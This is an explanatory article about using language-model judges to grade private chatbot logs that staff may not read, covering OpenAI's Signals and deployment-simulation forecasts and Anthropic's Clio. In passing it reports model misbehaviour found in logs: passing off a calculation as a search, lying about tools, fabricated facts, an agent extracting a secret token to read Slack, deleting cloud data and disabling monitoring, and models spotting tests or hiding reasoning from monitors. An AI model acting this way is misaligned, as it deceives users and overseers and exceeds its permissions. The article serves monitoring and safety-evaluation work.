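# Grading production logs with language models when no one at the company may read them

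## Why would a company grade conversations it cannot read?

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the company that runs it usually stores the question and the reply. Engineers call this record a production log, where "production" means the system is in real use rather than under test. A log may hold a single exchange or weeks of conversation, along with the time, an account number and a trace of any tools the system used.

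Logs contain a lot of personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes names and phone numbers, but also facts that may identify someone only in combination, such as a rare illness, a home town and an employer. Software can remove or mask the obvious identifiers before anyone works with the text (de-identification), but the surrounding details often remain, and someone who knows the person may still recognise them from those details. Many companies therefore promise that their staff will not read the conversations, and some have built their systems so that staff cannot.

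A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, can read a conversation and answer a question about it, so the company can keep the answer without anyone there reading the text. A model used this way is called an LLM judge (researchers also say "grader", "autorater" or "classifier"), and its written criteria are called the rubric. Rubrics tend to be plainly worded. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) applied such judges to part of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. The paper told the model that it was "an internal tool that classifies a message from a user" and asked it whether the last message seemed related to work. It also instructed the model not to carry out any request or run any code in the transcript, since the transcript consists largely of requests to a language model, which the judge might otherwise follow.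 The paper used another prompt to sort messages by what the user wanted, labelling a plea for advice "Asking" and a request to make an email more formal "Doing". A single label means little, but a company can combine a hundred thousand of them into statistics on how people use its chatbot.

Suppose a vendor sells clinics an assistant that summarises the letters hospital specialists send to family doctors, cutting two pages to five lines. The vendor wants to know how often a summary states a wrong dose. For example, a letter might prescribe 10 mg of methotrexate, an arthritis drug, once a week, and the summary might say 10 mg a day, an error that can kill. The vendor's staff are not allowed to read the letters. Instead, they write a rubric ("compare every drug, amount and frequency in the summary with the letter; answer yes if any differs") and have an LLM judge apply it to each letter and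 its summary. They receive only a count, such as 40 wrong doses in 10,000 summaries.

### What a company wants to know

The vendor's question is about answer quality, and Google has a similar real case in Recorder, its Pixel phone app that transcribes and summarises speech. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system in which a model on protected hardware sorts the app's transcripts by topic, and no person can inspect an individual user's transcripts. The system can also run an autorater that scores the accuracy of the app's summaries.

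OpenAI uses ChatGPT logs to look for misbehaviour by its models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from forbidden sexual content to deceiving the user about tools, across about 1.3 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking model was the judge, and it checked the last reply of each conversation for one kind of misbehaviour at a time. One kind was "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. The judge found it in about 35 of every 100,000 replies in GPT-5.4's production traffic.

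Misuse by customers can be harder to see, because a single conversation may not show it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a tool called Clio that has Claude summarise conversations and group similar ones, so that analysts see descriptions of the groups. *Clio* (2024) reports that the tool exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although each conversation on its own complied with the company's rules. The tool also showed that Anthropic's existing safety filters had wrongly flagged job seekers who wanted help with their own résumés, apparently because a résumé contains personal information.

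A company may also want to know what people use its product for. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of all usage. According to the HBS AI Institute's summary of their work, *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*, computer programming made up only 4.2% of messages in June 2025, and no member of the research team saw what users had written. On Anthropic's Claude.ai, by contrast, web and mobile app development alone accounted for over 10% of a million conversations. The two research teams defined their categories differently, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the gap is wide enough that neither company could safely have guessed its own users' habits from the other's.

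### Why invented test questions fall short

Before selling anything, the vendor should certainly test with fictional patient letters, which its staff could read freely without raising the privacy problem. But Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that "cannot account for real-world dynamics". A model may also respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so one good result does not guarantee another.

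OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes three problems with invented tests. First, somebody has to think of a failure before writing a test for it, and calculator hacking is not an obvious one. Second, test writers choose cases that they expect to cause trouble. If half of the vendor's invented letters contain a deliberately confusing dose, the error rate on those letters is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. Third, models increasingly recognise tests, which may change how they behave. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell evaluations from real use, the model labelled real traffic as a test 5.4% of the time, and traditional evaluations, made up mainly of synthetic examples, almost 100% of the time.

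Rare errors are also a problem, because finding one takes many conversations. If a fault occurs with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *n* is 3/*p*. In an example from its own work, OpenAI says a fault needs a true rate of roughly 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. If the clinic assistant garbles one dose in 10,000, the vendor needs some 30,000 letters for the same chance of seeing the error. Nobody will write that many convincing letters by hand. A language model could produce them overnight, but Lagzdin and Ramage caution that synthetic data may not represent real use, and a generated letter is likely to be tidier than one that a tired consultant dictated between appointments.

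Public conversations can partly substitute for private logs. OpenAI tried using WildChat in place of its private logs to predict how often a new model would misbehave. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent private data, so the public data was informative but less accurate. There may be no comparable public collection of letters between doctors.

Invented tests are still necessary. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of a million, as OpenAI acknowledges, and if that failure is dangerous enough, someone has to test for it deliberately.

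### Four meanings of "cannot inspect"

Why not have a few trusted employees read the logs? Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, the research paper behind Anthropic's tool, point to the sensitive personal and business information that users share, and to the strain on reviewers, whose work is repetitive and sometimes distressing. Scale matters too. At one minute per conversation, the 1.3 million in OpenAI's study would occupy a full-time reader for about eleven years. (Tamkin and colleagues also mention competition, though that is a reason not to publish usage data, since rivals could learn from it, and has no bearing on reading the logs in-house.)

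Even where a company would like to read, something may stop it, and the word "cannot" covers very different obstacles.

| What stops people reading | Where the text is | May software still read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal policy bars staff | On the company's servers, in readable form | Yes, any program the company chooses |
| A contract forbids it | Usually on the vendor's servers | Only for uses that the contract or the law permits |
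| The text is encrypted, or the customer holds it | In the customer's storage, or locked with a key that the company's staff lack | Yes, if the customer or the user's device has authorised the program |
| The company deletes the text, or it never leaves the user's device | Nowhere, or on the device | Only before deletion, or on the device itself |

A policy is the weakest of these barriers because the company writes both the policy and its exceptions. Anthropic tells users of its consumer products that employees cannot access their conversations by default. The exceptions are when a user consents while giving feedback and when designated safety staff need access to enforce the company's usage rules.

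The clinic vendor has to establish that its contract lets software grade the letters at all, which is a separate matter from keeping its staff away from them. Under sample terms published by HHS, the US health department, a vendor may use patient information only as its contract permits or the law requires. The parties should state whether the vendor may even de-identify the information, and a clause permitting data aggregation services is optional. Some customers of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, meanwhile, have no right to let outsiders review their data. Those who qualify can have human review switched off, though Microsoft warns that it may then detect abuse less accurately.

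Some companies face technical barriers to reading conversations, such as encryption or storage that the customer controls. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, in which business customers store the text themselves or hold the only keys to it. OpenAI's software looks for dangerous patterns across conversations, and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement, except that the alerts go directly to the customer. Google's Recorder sends some transcripts off the phone for users who have opted in, but encrypts them so that only programs the phone has approved can unlock them.

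Deletion restricts grading the most. Zero data retention is a contractual promise not to keep prompts and responses after a request has been processed, so software can check each exchange only as it passes through. If the clinic vendor made this promise and then thought of a better rubric in June, it could not apply it to the letters from May.

### What can go wrong

The grades may be wrong, the results may identify someone, and it may be impossible to verify the promise that no one reads the conversations.

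Some of the 40 summaries out of 10,000 that the judge flagged for wrong doses may have only turned "5 mg twice a day" into "10 mg a day", which keeps the daily total correct, and the judge may have missed a misplaced decimal point elsewhere. A vendor with access would read the 40 letters to check the flags. Even people who can read the text disagree about labels, though. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), two human reviewers and a model sorted the same conversations by area of use, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.605, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The model agreed with one reviewer more often than the two reviewers agreed with each other, so the question itself caused some of the disagreement. A judge should do better on doses, which are more clear-cut than areas of use, but the vendor cannot confirm this on its own letters. *Investigating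 Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which used 25 LLM classifiers to detect emotional cues, treats their output as descriptive statistics and accepts that they will sometimes misjudge a single conversation. That is reasonable if the mistakes roughly cancel out, but if a judge mostly errs in one direction, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

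Even a count can identify a patient. Suppose the vendor breaks its monthly figures down by clinic and drug, and a village practice shows one wrong dose of a medicine that only one of its patients takes. Anyone who knows the village could name that patient. Tamkin and colleagues' definition of private information covers such cases, because it includes anything that could identify a small group or a particular organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. The vendor could merge all the clinics and drugs into one figure, but it would then no longer learn which drug the assistant gets wrong. Written summaries add another risk, since a model may copy an identifying detail from a conversation into its summary. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attempt to extract private information from the output of systems like Clio.

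The clinics have only the vendor's word that nobody reads the letters. An engineer with the database password could open one without changing the monthly count. Large companies have this problem too. When OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders could not yet check the claim that no one at the company reads the conversations, because OpenAI had not published the technical details. Google has tried to address the same doubt about Recorder by publishing the code and running it on hardware that can attest which program is running. Lagzdin and Ramage note that the resulting guarantee is subject to known weaknesses in the current generation of that hardware.

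## How does a model grade conversations that no person reads?

Grading a conversation takes a single call to a model. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which conversations the model may see, what to remove from them first, and how much of the model's answer anyone may look at afterwards. OpenAI runs a fairly complete example called Signals, a set of public monthly figures on how people use ChatGPT. It has published the prompts and arithmetic behind the figures, so an outsider can follow nearly every step. The October 2026 update of OpenAI's *Signals individual data* extended the figures to September. The prompts come from an earlier study by Chatterji and colleagues, which covered 1.5 million conversations according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

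### From the log to a published figure

The pipeline first excludes some conversations. Signals leaves out business accounts and any account without a declared age of at least 18. Such exclusions usually keep a promise to somebody, but they also change what the result describes. OpenAI acknowledges that its figures probably understate business use. No later step can correct this, because the judge never receives the missing messages. If the clinic vendor's largest customers refused permission for grading, its error rate would describe only the small practices that remained, whose letters may well be shorter and simpler.

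The company then draws a random sample from what is left, which for Signals is 100,000 messages a month. Choosing conversations by hand would require someone to read them, and choosing by keyword would mostly find failures that someone had already thought of. If the company samples messages, a person who sends 300 a month counts 300 times as much as a person who sends one. That works for estimating what share of messages concern work, but it would badly distort an estimate of how many people use ChatGPT for work. A random sample also contains very few rare events. Williams and colleagues suggest that future studies could over-sample conversations where trouble is likely and then correct for the bias, which would find more failures with the same amount of computing.

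Next, software removes names and other identifying details. Signals does this before the judge sees anything, which limits what the judge could repeat, but sometimes the judge needs those details as evidence. Suppose a letter discusses a mother and daughter with the same condition, and the summary gives the daughter's dose to the mother. If the software has replaced both names with "[NAME]", the judge can't detect the mistake. The vendor could use consistent stand-ins ("Patient A", "Patient B"), which distinguish the two women but leave all the details about each one linked. Or it could let the judge read the original letter and clean only the output, but then privacy depends on the machine the judge runs on and the rules for accessing it. None of these options is clearly best for every rubric, and masking software misses some identifiers.

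The judge then applies the same rubric, word for word, to everything in the sample. A message that reads "make it shorter" could refer to a love letter or a tender document, so Chatterji and colleagues also gave the judge the ten preceding messages. More context should improve the labels, but it exposes more of the user's life to the model. Keeping the rubric fixed makes results comparable from month to month, but it also preserves any mistake in the wording. Revising the rubric means that old conversations have to be graded again before old and new scores can be compared. After OpenAI changed the graders for one of its safety test sets, it had to recompute GPT-5's old scores before comparing them with those of later models. A company can't do this for conversations it has deleted.

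The strictest privacy control in the pipeline is limiting the model's output to a fixed set of labels. The Signals prompt on work-related messages allows only "1" or "0", and the prompt on topics allows only 24 labels, including "other" and "unclear". An ordinary program can reject any other output, so no sentence from a conversation can get through. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information about a message, and a choice among 24 labels carries fewer than five (log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6), which is too little to encode a surname.

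An engineer who sees only a "1" from the clinic vendor's judge also can't tell whether the summary had the wrong drug or the wrong frequency, or whether the judge misread the letter. A free-text reason, such as "flagged because Mrs Okafor's methotrexate changed from weekly to daily", would make this clear, but it would also disclose her name and treatment. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had their judge write a short justification and a description of each problem, but they were grading replies to public conversations from WildChat. On private logs, a reasonable compromise is a closed list of reasons, such as "wrong drug", "wrong amount", "wrong frequency" and "other", which the vendor could work out using fictional letters. An error of a kind nobody foresaw would then be counted under "other", and the only sign of it would be an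 increase in that category.

After the model labels the conversations, the company counts the labels and must choose whether to keep the label for each conversation or only the totals. Keeping the labels lets analysts investigate new questions later, such as whether wrong doses cluster in one month, but a table that links account numbers to labels like "self-harm" is itself a sensitive record.

Small totals then have to be hidden, since a count of one may identify a person. Signals merges rare kinds of work activity into a single "Other" group, and Chatterji and colleagues printed an X in table cells that covered too few people. This hides rare events, which are often what a safety team most wants to see. For example, the village practice with a single wrong dose would disappear from the vendor's table.

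Fine breakdowns also become unreliable because each category contains fewer messages. If 30% of 100,000 sampled messages concern writing, the standard error is about 0.14 percentage points. If only 200 of those messages came from one small US state, the standard error for that state would be more than 3 points. OpenAI warns that its state-level figures vary more for this reason. It also adds random noise to the counts before release to provide a mathematical privacy guarantee.

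### Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

Signals describes what has already happened. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues published deployment simulation, a method that uses private logs to predict what will happen with a new model before a company releases it.

The researchers take a real conversation with the current model and cut it off just after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model (the "candidate") then writes the next reply, and LLM judges label it. Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for 17.5% of 2,340. The software deletes GPT-5.2's answer, GPT-5.4 writes a new one, and a judge checks it for calculator hacking (passing off a browser calculation as a search). The researchers repeat this over a large sample and use the share of flagged replies to forecast how often the candidate will behave this way after release. Once it is released, they run the same judges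 on its real traffic and compare the actual rate with the forecast.

For a candidate model X and a model Y in service, r(X → Y) is the rate of a given misbehaviour when X replies to conversation openings collected from Y. The researchers use it to forecast r(X), the rate once X is in service. The forecast will be good if people bring roughly the same conversations to X as they brought to Y, and if X behaves in the simulation as it does in the live product. The method simulates only one reply to each opening, with no further turns from the user. Preliminary experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

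The data came from four successive models:

| Model in service | Dates of the sample | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | about 700,000 |

All four were the "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they reply. According to OpenAI, the method can't measure rates below about one case in 200,000 messages with samples of this size.

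Williams and colleagues excluded a great deal of traffic from grading. They used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, conversations by OpenAI employees, and everything from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models) and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also dropped conversations with file attachments, because their software could not process them. They acknowledge that the resulting rates best represent the traffic that remained.

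Those exclusions probably affect the results. People may opt out of data sharing or open a Temporary Chat because the subject is delicate, so the rates of bad replies about self-harm or sex could be different in those conversations. The data also omit any conversation in which a family doctor uploads a hospital letter as a file, and every product like the clinic vendor's if it runs through the API. This doesn't make the study's figures wrong, but its "rate in production" covers only the part of production that OpenAI could grade.

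As the judge, GPT-5 Thinking looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern forbidden or harmful content, such as hate, extremist propaganda, help with violent crime, and replies that feed a user's delusions or emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as claiming to work in the background when nothing is running, inventing the results of a tool, and reporting an unfinished task as finished. For these nine, the judge also reads the graded model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its reply. Some of the definitions depend on it. The "fabricated facts" label, for example, applies when a model presents something as true although its own chain of thought indicates otherwise.

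### How good the forecasts were

A forecast is useful only if it beats easier methods, so Williams and colleagues compared theirs with two. The first, Challenging Prompts, is a test set that OpenAI already uses in launch decisions. It consists of real prompts that had provoked bad replies from earlier models. The second method assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model.

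Among the forbidden-content categories that Challenging Prompts covers, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. Deployment simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). The gap is large, but 13 cases is a small sample, and three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where the test set recorded no failures for any model and so could not predict a change either way. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, deployment simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. These results are probably closer to what a safety team should expect, because nobody can know before a release which rates will change a lot.

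Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of misbehaviour and model. OpenAI gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 15 or 7. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any method that gets this ordering right will correlate well with the actual rates. Across the 20 rates that Williams and colleagues list for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates. Using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast, with no simulation, gives about 0.87.

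The old rates turned out to be hard to beat. Before looking at GPT-5.4's real traffic, the researchers had registered the prediction that their method would be more accurate than assuming no change. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. If the judge flags K replies out of N and the forecast rate was p, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, with a p-value of 0.66. If chance alone had decided which method won each category, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would turn up about two times in three. The data therefore give no support to the registered claim.

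A few of the GPT-5.4 rates, in flagged replies per 100,000, show how uneven the performance was:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
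| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly, while a company relying on the old rate would have had no warning. For harassment and fabricated facts, the old rate was a much better predictor than the simulation. The simulation came closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute this to some fixed bias in their pipeline, which matters most when there is little real change to detect. That seems a fair reading, and it suggests that the method is better for warning of large shifts than for estimating exact rates.

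The researchers report that they registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Later they found two errors, both of which had favoured their own method. One had made Challenging Prompts look weaker than it was. The other was a copying mistake that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. After the corrections, the simulation still beat Challenging Prompts on rates in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers say this result should not count as confirmation because they had already seen the outcomes when they made the corrections.

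### What went wrong with calculator hacking

The forecast for calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11 per 100,000, so the forecast implied that the rate would fall sharply, when in fact it tripled.

To find the cause of errors like this, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply to openings taken from its own traffic. The model and the conversations are the same as in real use, so any remaining difference between the simulated and real rates must come from the simulated surroundings, meaning the software that runs the model, its settings, or the tools it can call. They then compared these replies with GPT-5.4's simulated replies to openings from GPT-5.2's traffic, to isolate the effect of users bringing different conversations to a new model.

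Differences between the simulated and real surroundings caused most of the large errors, including this one. The researchers estimate that with a perfectly faithful simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed the mismatch. It makes sense that an unfaithful simulation would distort the estimate for calculator hacking more than the one for hate speech, since calculator hacking consists entirely of misusing a tool and then misdescribing that use.

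Changes in what users asked also mattered, but less. While a single model was in service, the rate of a given misbehaviour often drifted more from week to week than it changed between one model and the next. Some of this drift may come from OpenAI adjusting the model's standing instructions. The researchers therefore recommend sampling the most recent conversations available.

Tools are a harder problem than mismatched software, because a web page may have changed since the original conversation and a file may no longer exist. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be worse, because it could do the damage that the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead have another language model invent the tool's response. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff and had a judge based on GPT-5.4 guess which of two runs was real. When the simulating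 model had no extra help, the judge picked the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. When it had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean that the judge could not tell the runs apart.

### Why real openings seldom look like tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which would lead the company to underestimate the risk. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of behavioural tests.

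Models often recognise tests by crude cues. Williams and colleagues looked at why GPT-5.2 labelled particular transcripts as tests, and its explanations mostly cited format, such as a question laid out like an exam or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". A conversation that a real person began for their own reasons has few such cues, and the simulation leaves the person's words unchanged apart from masking. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, against 5.4% of real ones. Many of the misclassified real conversations seem to have come from people idly trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork, which looks like an exam.

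Asking a model to spot a test measures its ability to do so when prompted, so the researchers also looked for signs that it wondered about this unprompted. A second model searched GPT-5.2's chains of thought for reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the reply, which the researchers call metagaming. It found metagaming in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of simulated ones, compared with 62% in tests that other researchers had designed to provoke scheming and 76% in tests of cheating on tasks. Replayed conversations were therefore much closer to real use than invented ones by this measure too.

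Newer models may be reducing the advantage, at least in coding. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex. GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. Astra received 34 flags and Sol 73 for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. When OpenAI removed every task on which either model had expressed suspicion of an evaluation, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags, so expressed suspicion does not seem to explain its better record.

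A model may suspect it is being tested without writing that down. OpenAI therefore gives more weight to another check, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to pick the real run from a pair containing one real and one simulated run. Sol chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing, but Astra is more capable than Sol and may notice differences that Sol misses.

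The Codex tasks came from OpenAI's own employees, so the company could describe individual cases. In one, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Readers can judge whether extracting the token deserved a serious flag. For the ChatGPT study, OpenAI published only rates and statistical comparisons, so readers can't check individual flags.

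### The forecast and the outcome share a judge

A forecast can match the rate later measured in real traffic even if the judge makes consistent mistakes. The simulation predicted 198 lies about tools per 100,000 replies, and real traffic then yielded 207. GPT-5 Thinking produced both numbers with the same prompt, so any consistent mistake would affect both.

Suppose the clinic vendor's judge misses half of all wrong doses. Before releasing a new version of the assistant, the vendor replays old letters, and the judge flags 20 summaries in 10,000. After the release, it again flags 20 in 10,000. The forecast matches the measured rate, but the true figure was 40 both times. If the judge instead keeps flagging harmless rewordings, the two rates can match while both are too high. A match therefore shows only that the simulation reproduces whatever the judge reacts to. Williams and colleagues describe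 their rates as the outputs of fixed measurement procedures that OpenAI had validated for earlier safety reports and that may still be imperfect. Measuring the judge's errors requires some text that people can read.

If a judge's error is constant, comparisons between models still hold. For example, a judge that misses half of the wrong doses from both versions still ranks the two correctly. But the comparison can mislead when a new model changes how much evidence the judge gets. A judge that looks for deception in the chain of thought will find less of it if the model becomes more honest, but also if the model just stops writing its intentions down. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, which OpenAI used to decide which Codex runs to flag. Part of the drop from 73 serious flags to 34 could therefore come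 from Astra writing down less, though probably not all of it, because Astra also did better in tests of the models' actions. In one of these, Sol attacked a planted decoy system in 55% of attempts, and Astra never did. The flag counts alone cannot separate the two explanations, and neither could a forecast that relied on the same judge.

A second judge can partly check whether the first is biased. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies by how often an OpenAI judge found fault with their replies, and worried that the judge might favour OpenAI's models. When they repeated the ranking with an older OpenAI model, o3, as the judge, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models swapped places. This suggests that the ranking does not depend on the quirks of one judge. But both judges came from OpenAI, so the comparison could not detect a bias they share.

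## How can unexpected problems be found in logs that no one reads?

A second judge with the same rubric will miss whatever the rubric leaves out. The clinic vendor's rubric compares only drugs, amounts and frequencies. If the assistant keeps dropping the line that asks the family doctor to arrange a blood test, those summaries will all pass, however many judges grade them. Someone who read fifty letters alongside their summaries would probably notice the omission, but the vendor's staff aren't allowed to read them.

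A model can answer an open question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, instead of checking for a specific fault. Software can then group similar answers. Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, works this way. Tamkin and colleagues published its prompts and most of its settings in December 2024, so readers can trace how it processes a conversation.

### From one conversation to a named group

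Suppose the vendor builds a copy of Clio and adds a chat box where doctors can query a summary. One doctor types, "You left out the blood test Dr Lindqvist wanted for Mrs Okafor in two weeks. Put it back."

First, a model reads the conversation and answers a set of questions about it, called facets. One of Clio's standard facets asks for the user's overall request. The prompt limits the answer to two sentences and forbids proper nouns, including names and places, so the answer might be "to restore a missing follow-up test to the summary of a medical letter". An ordinary program can compute other facets, such as the number of messages. The choice of facet determines which conversations are grouped together. If the vendor had asked about the user's prompting style instead, this message would have been grouped with other curt commands, and the grouping would not have shown that a blood test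 was missing.

A second, much smaller model turns the answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the sentence as a point in space. Sentences with similar meanings are close together, so "add the omitted scan to this referral summary" should be near the first request even though they share few words.

An algorithm called k-means then divides the points into *k* clusters. It starts with *k* centres, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments settle. In doing so it tries to make the total squared distance between points and their centres as small as it can:

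Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ₍c(i)₎‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of answer *i*, and μ₍c(i)₎ is the centre of the cluster that contains it. The analyst chooses *k*. If *k* is too small, the missing blood tests end up in a broad cluster about correcting documents, where they are hard to notice. If it is too large, they are split among several clusters that each look unimportant. Anthropic uses many thousands of clusters for large datasets but keeps the exact numbers secret, because a spammer could use them to estimate how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

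Next, the system discards clusters that cover too few conversations or too few separate accounts, so a cluster of 300 complaints from one doctor would be dropped. For each remaining cluster, a model reads 50 random answers from the cluster and the 50 nearest answers outside it, then writes a two-sentence description and a name of up to ten words. The outside answers help the model identify what is distinctive about the cluster. With them, it might choose the name "Restore missing follow-up tests to summaries of medical letters"; without them, it might choose "Edit medical documents".

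Finally, another model call checks each cluster's name and description for details that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation, and the system removes any cluster that fails. In Anthropic's own tests, this left almost no private information in the output, although the *CLIOPATRA* attack targets these safeguards.

Since a large run produces thousands of clusters, Clio also has a model sort them into broader categories, and those into still broader ones. An analyst at the vendor could open a category on correcting summaries, find the one on missing tests, and see how many conversations it holds and in which languages. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, almost all of it for the first step, in which the model reads every conversation.

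### What Anthropic found this way

A comparison of clusters revealed the résumés that Anthropic's safety filters had wrongly flagged. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, averaged the ratings within each cluster, and compared them with how often the filters had flagged the same conversations. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), and the clusters where they disagreed revealed possible errors in the filters. The filters often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also flagged harmless conversations about Dungeons & Dragons, apparently because a list of a monster's attacks and damage looks violent. Either measure may be wrong when the two disagree, but the researchers treated the model's ratings as the truth.

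Clustering also helps when a company expects trouble but doesn't know what kind. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and voting, then ran Clio on those alone. Election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of use over the year and just over 1% in the last weeks before the vote, according to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024). Most of what the company removed was ordinary campaigning that its rules forbid, such as writing campaign material.

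These safety investigations did not follow the privacy rules described above. For them, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Clio found suspicious clusters, such as the accounts producing search-engine spam, without staff reading the conversations. Some of the authorised staff could then read the flagged conversations and decide whether they were really abuse. The clinic vendor may have nobody who is allowed to read conversations for this check.

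Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is also poor at finding rare events, so an analyst who finds no cluster about missing tests can't conclude that no tests are missing.

### How accurate are the clusters?

Anthropic tested Clio in two ways, on conversations that Claude had invented and on real ones that authorised staff read.

| What the test measured | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation lands in the right one of 20 broad topics | 19,476 invented conversations | 94% |
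| The same for harmful subjects, with 18 topics | 19,488 invented conversations | 84% |
| Summary reflects the conversation | 200 real conversations | 96% |
| Conversation does not clearly belong in its cluster | 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters | 3% on average |
| Model's 1–5 rating of concern follows the human rating | The same 200 real conversations | Rank correlation of 0.84 |

Random guessing would have scored 5% on the first test. The invented conversations covered 15 languages, and accuracy stayed above 92% in all of them. The researchers attribute the fall to 84% partly to Claude's reluctance to write about or sort harmful material, and partly to overlapping categories.

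The 94% measures how well Clio sorted its own small clusters into 20 broad topics that the researchers gave it, so it doesn't measure discovery. When Clio had to invent the broad topics too, the researchers judged the result by eye and found it mostly sensible, but a large share of the conversations about geopolitics ended up in a category that also covered fixing technology. The invented conversations were probably also easier to sort than real ones, because Claude wrote each one to fit a single narrow topic.

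The hand checks are more informative because they used real traffic. Half of the 200 conversations were a random sample and half had triggered a safety filter. The summaries were accurate for 93% of the random half, but with only 100 conversations, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. Most of the errors came from long conversations in which the user asked for several things. The summaries left out some requests but tended to include any harmful ones, which makes the traffic as a whole look more harmful than it is.

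### Letting outsiders ask the questions

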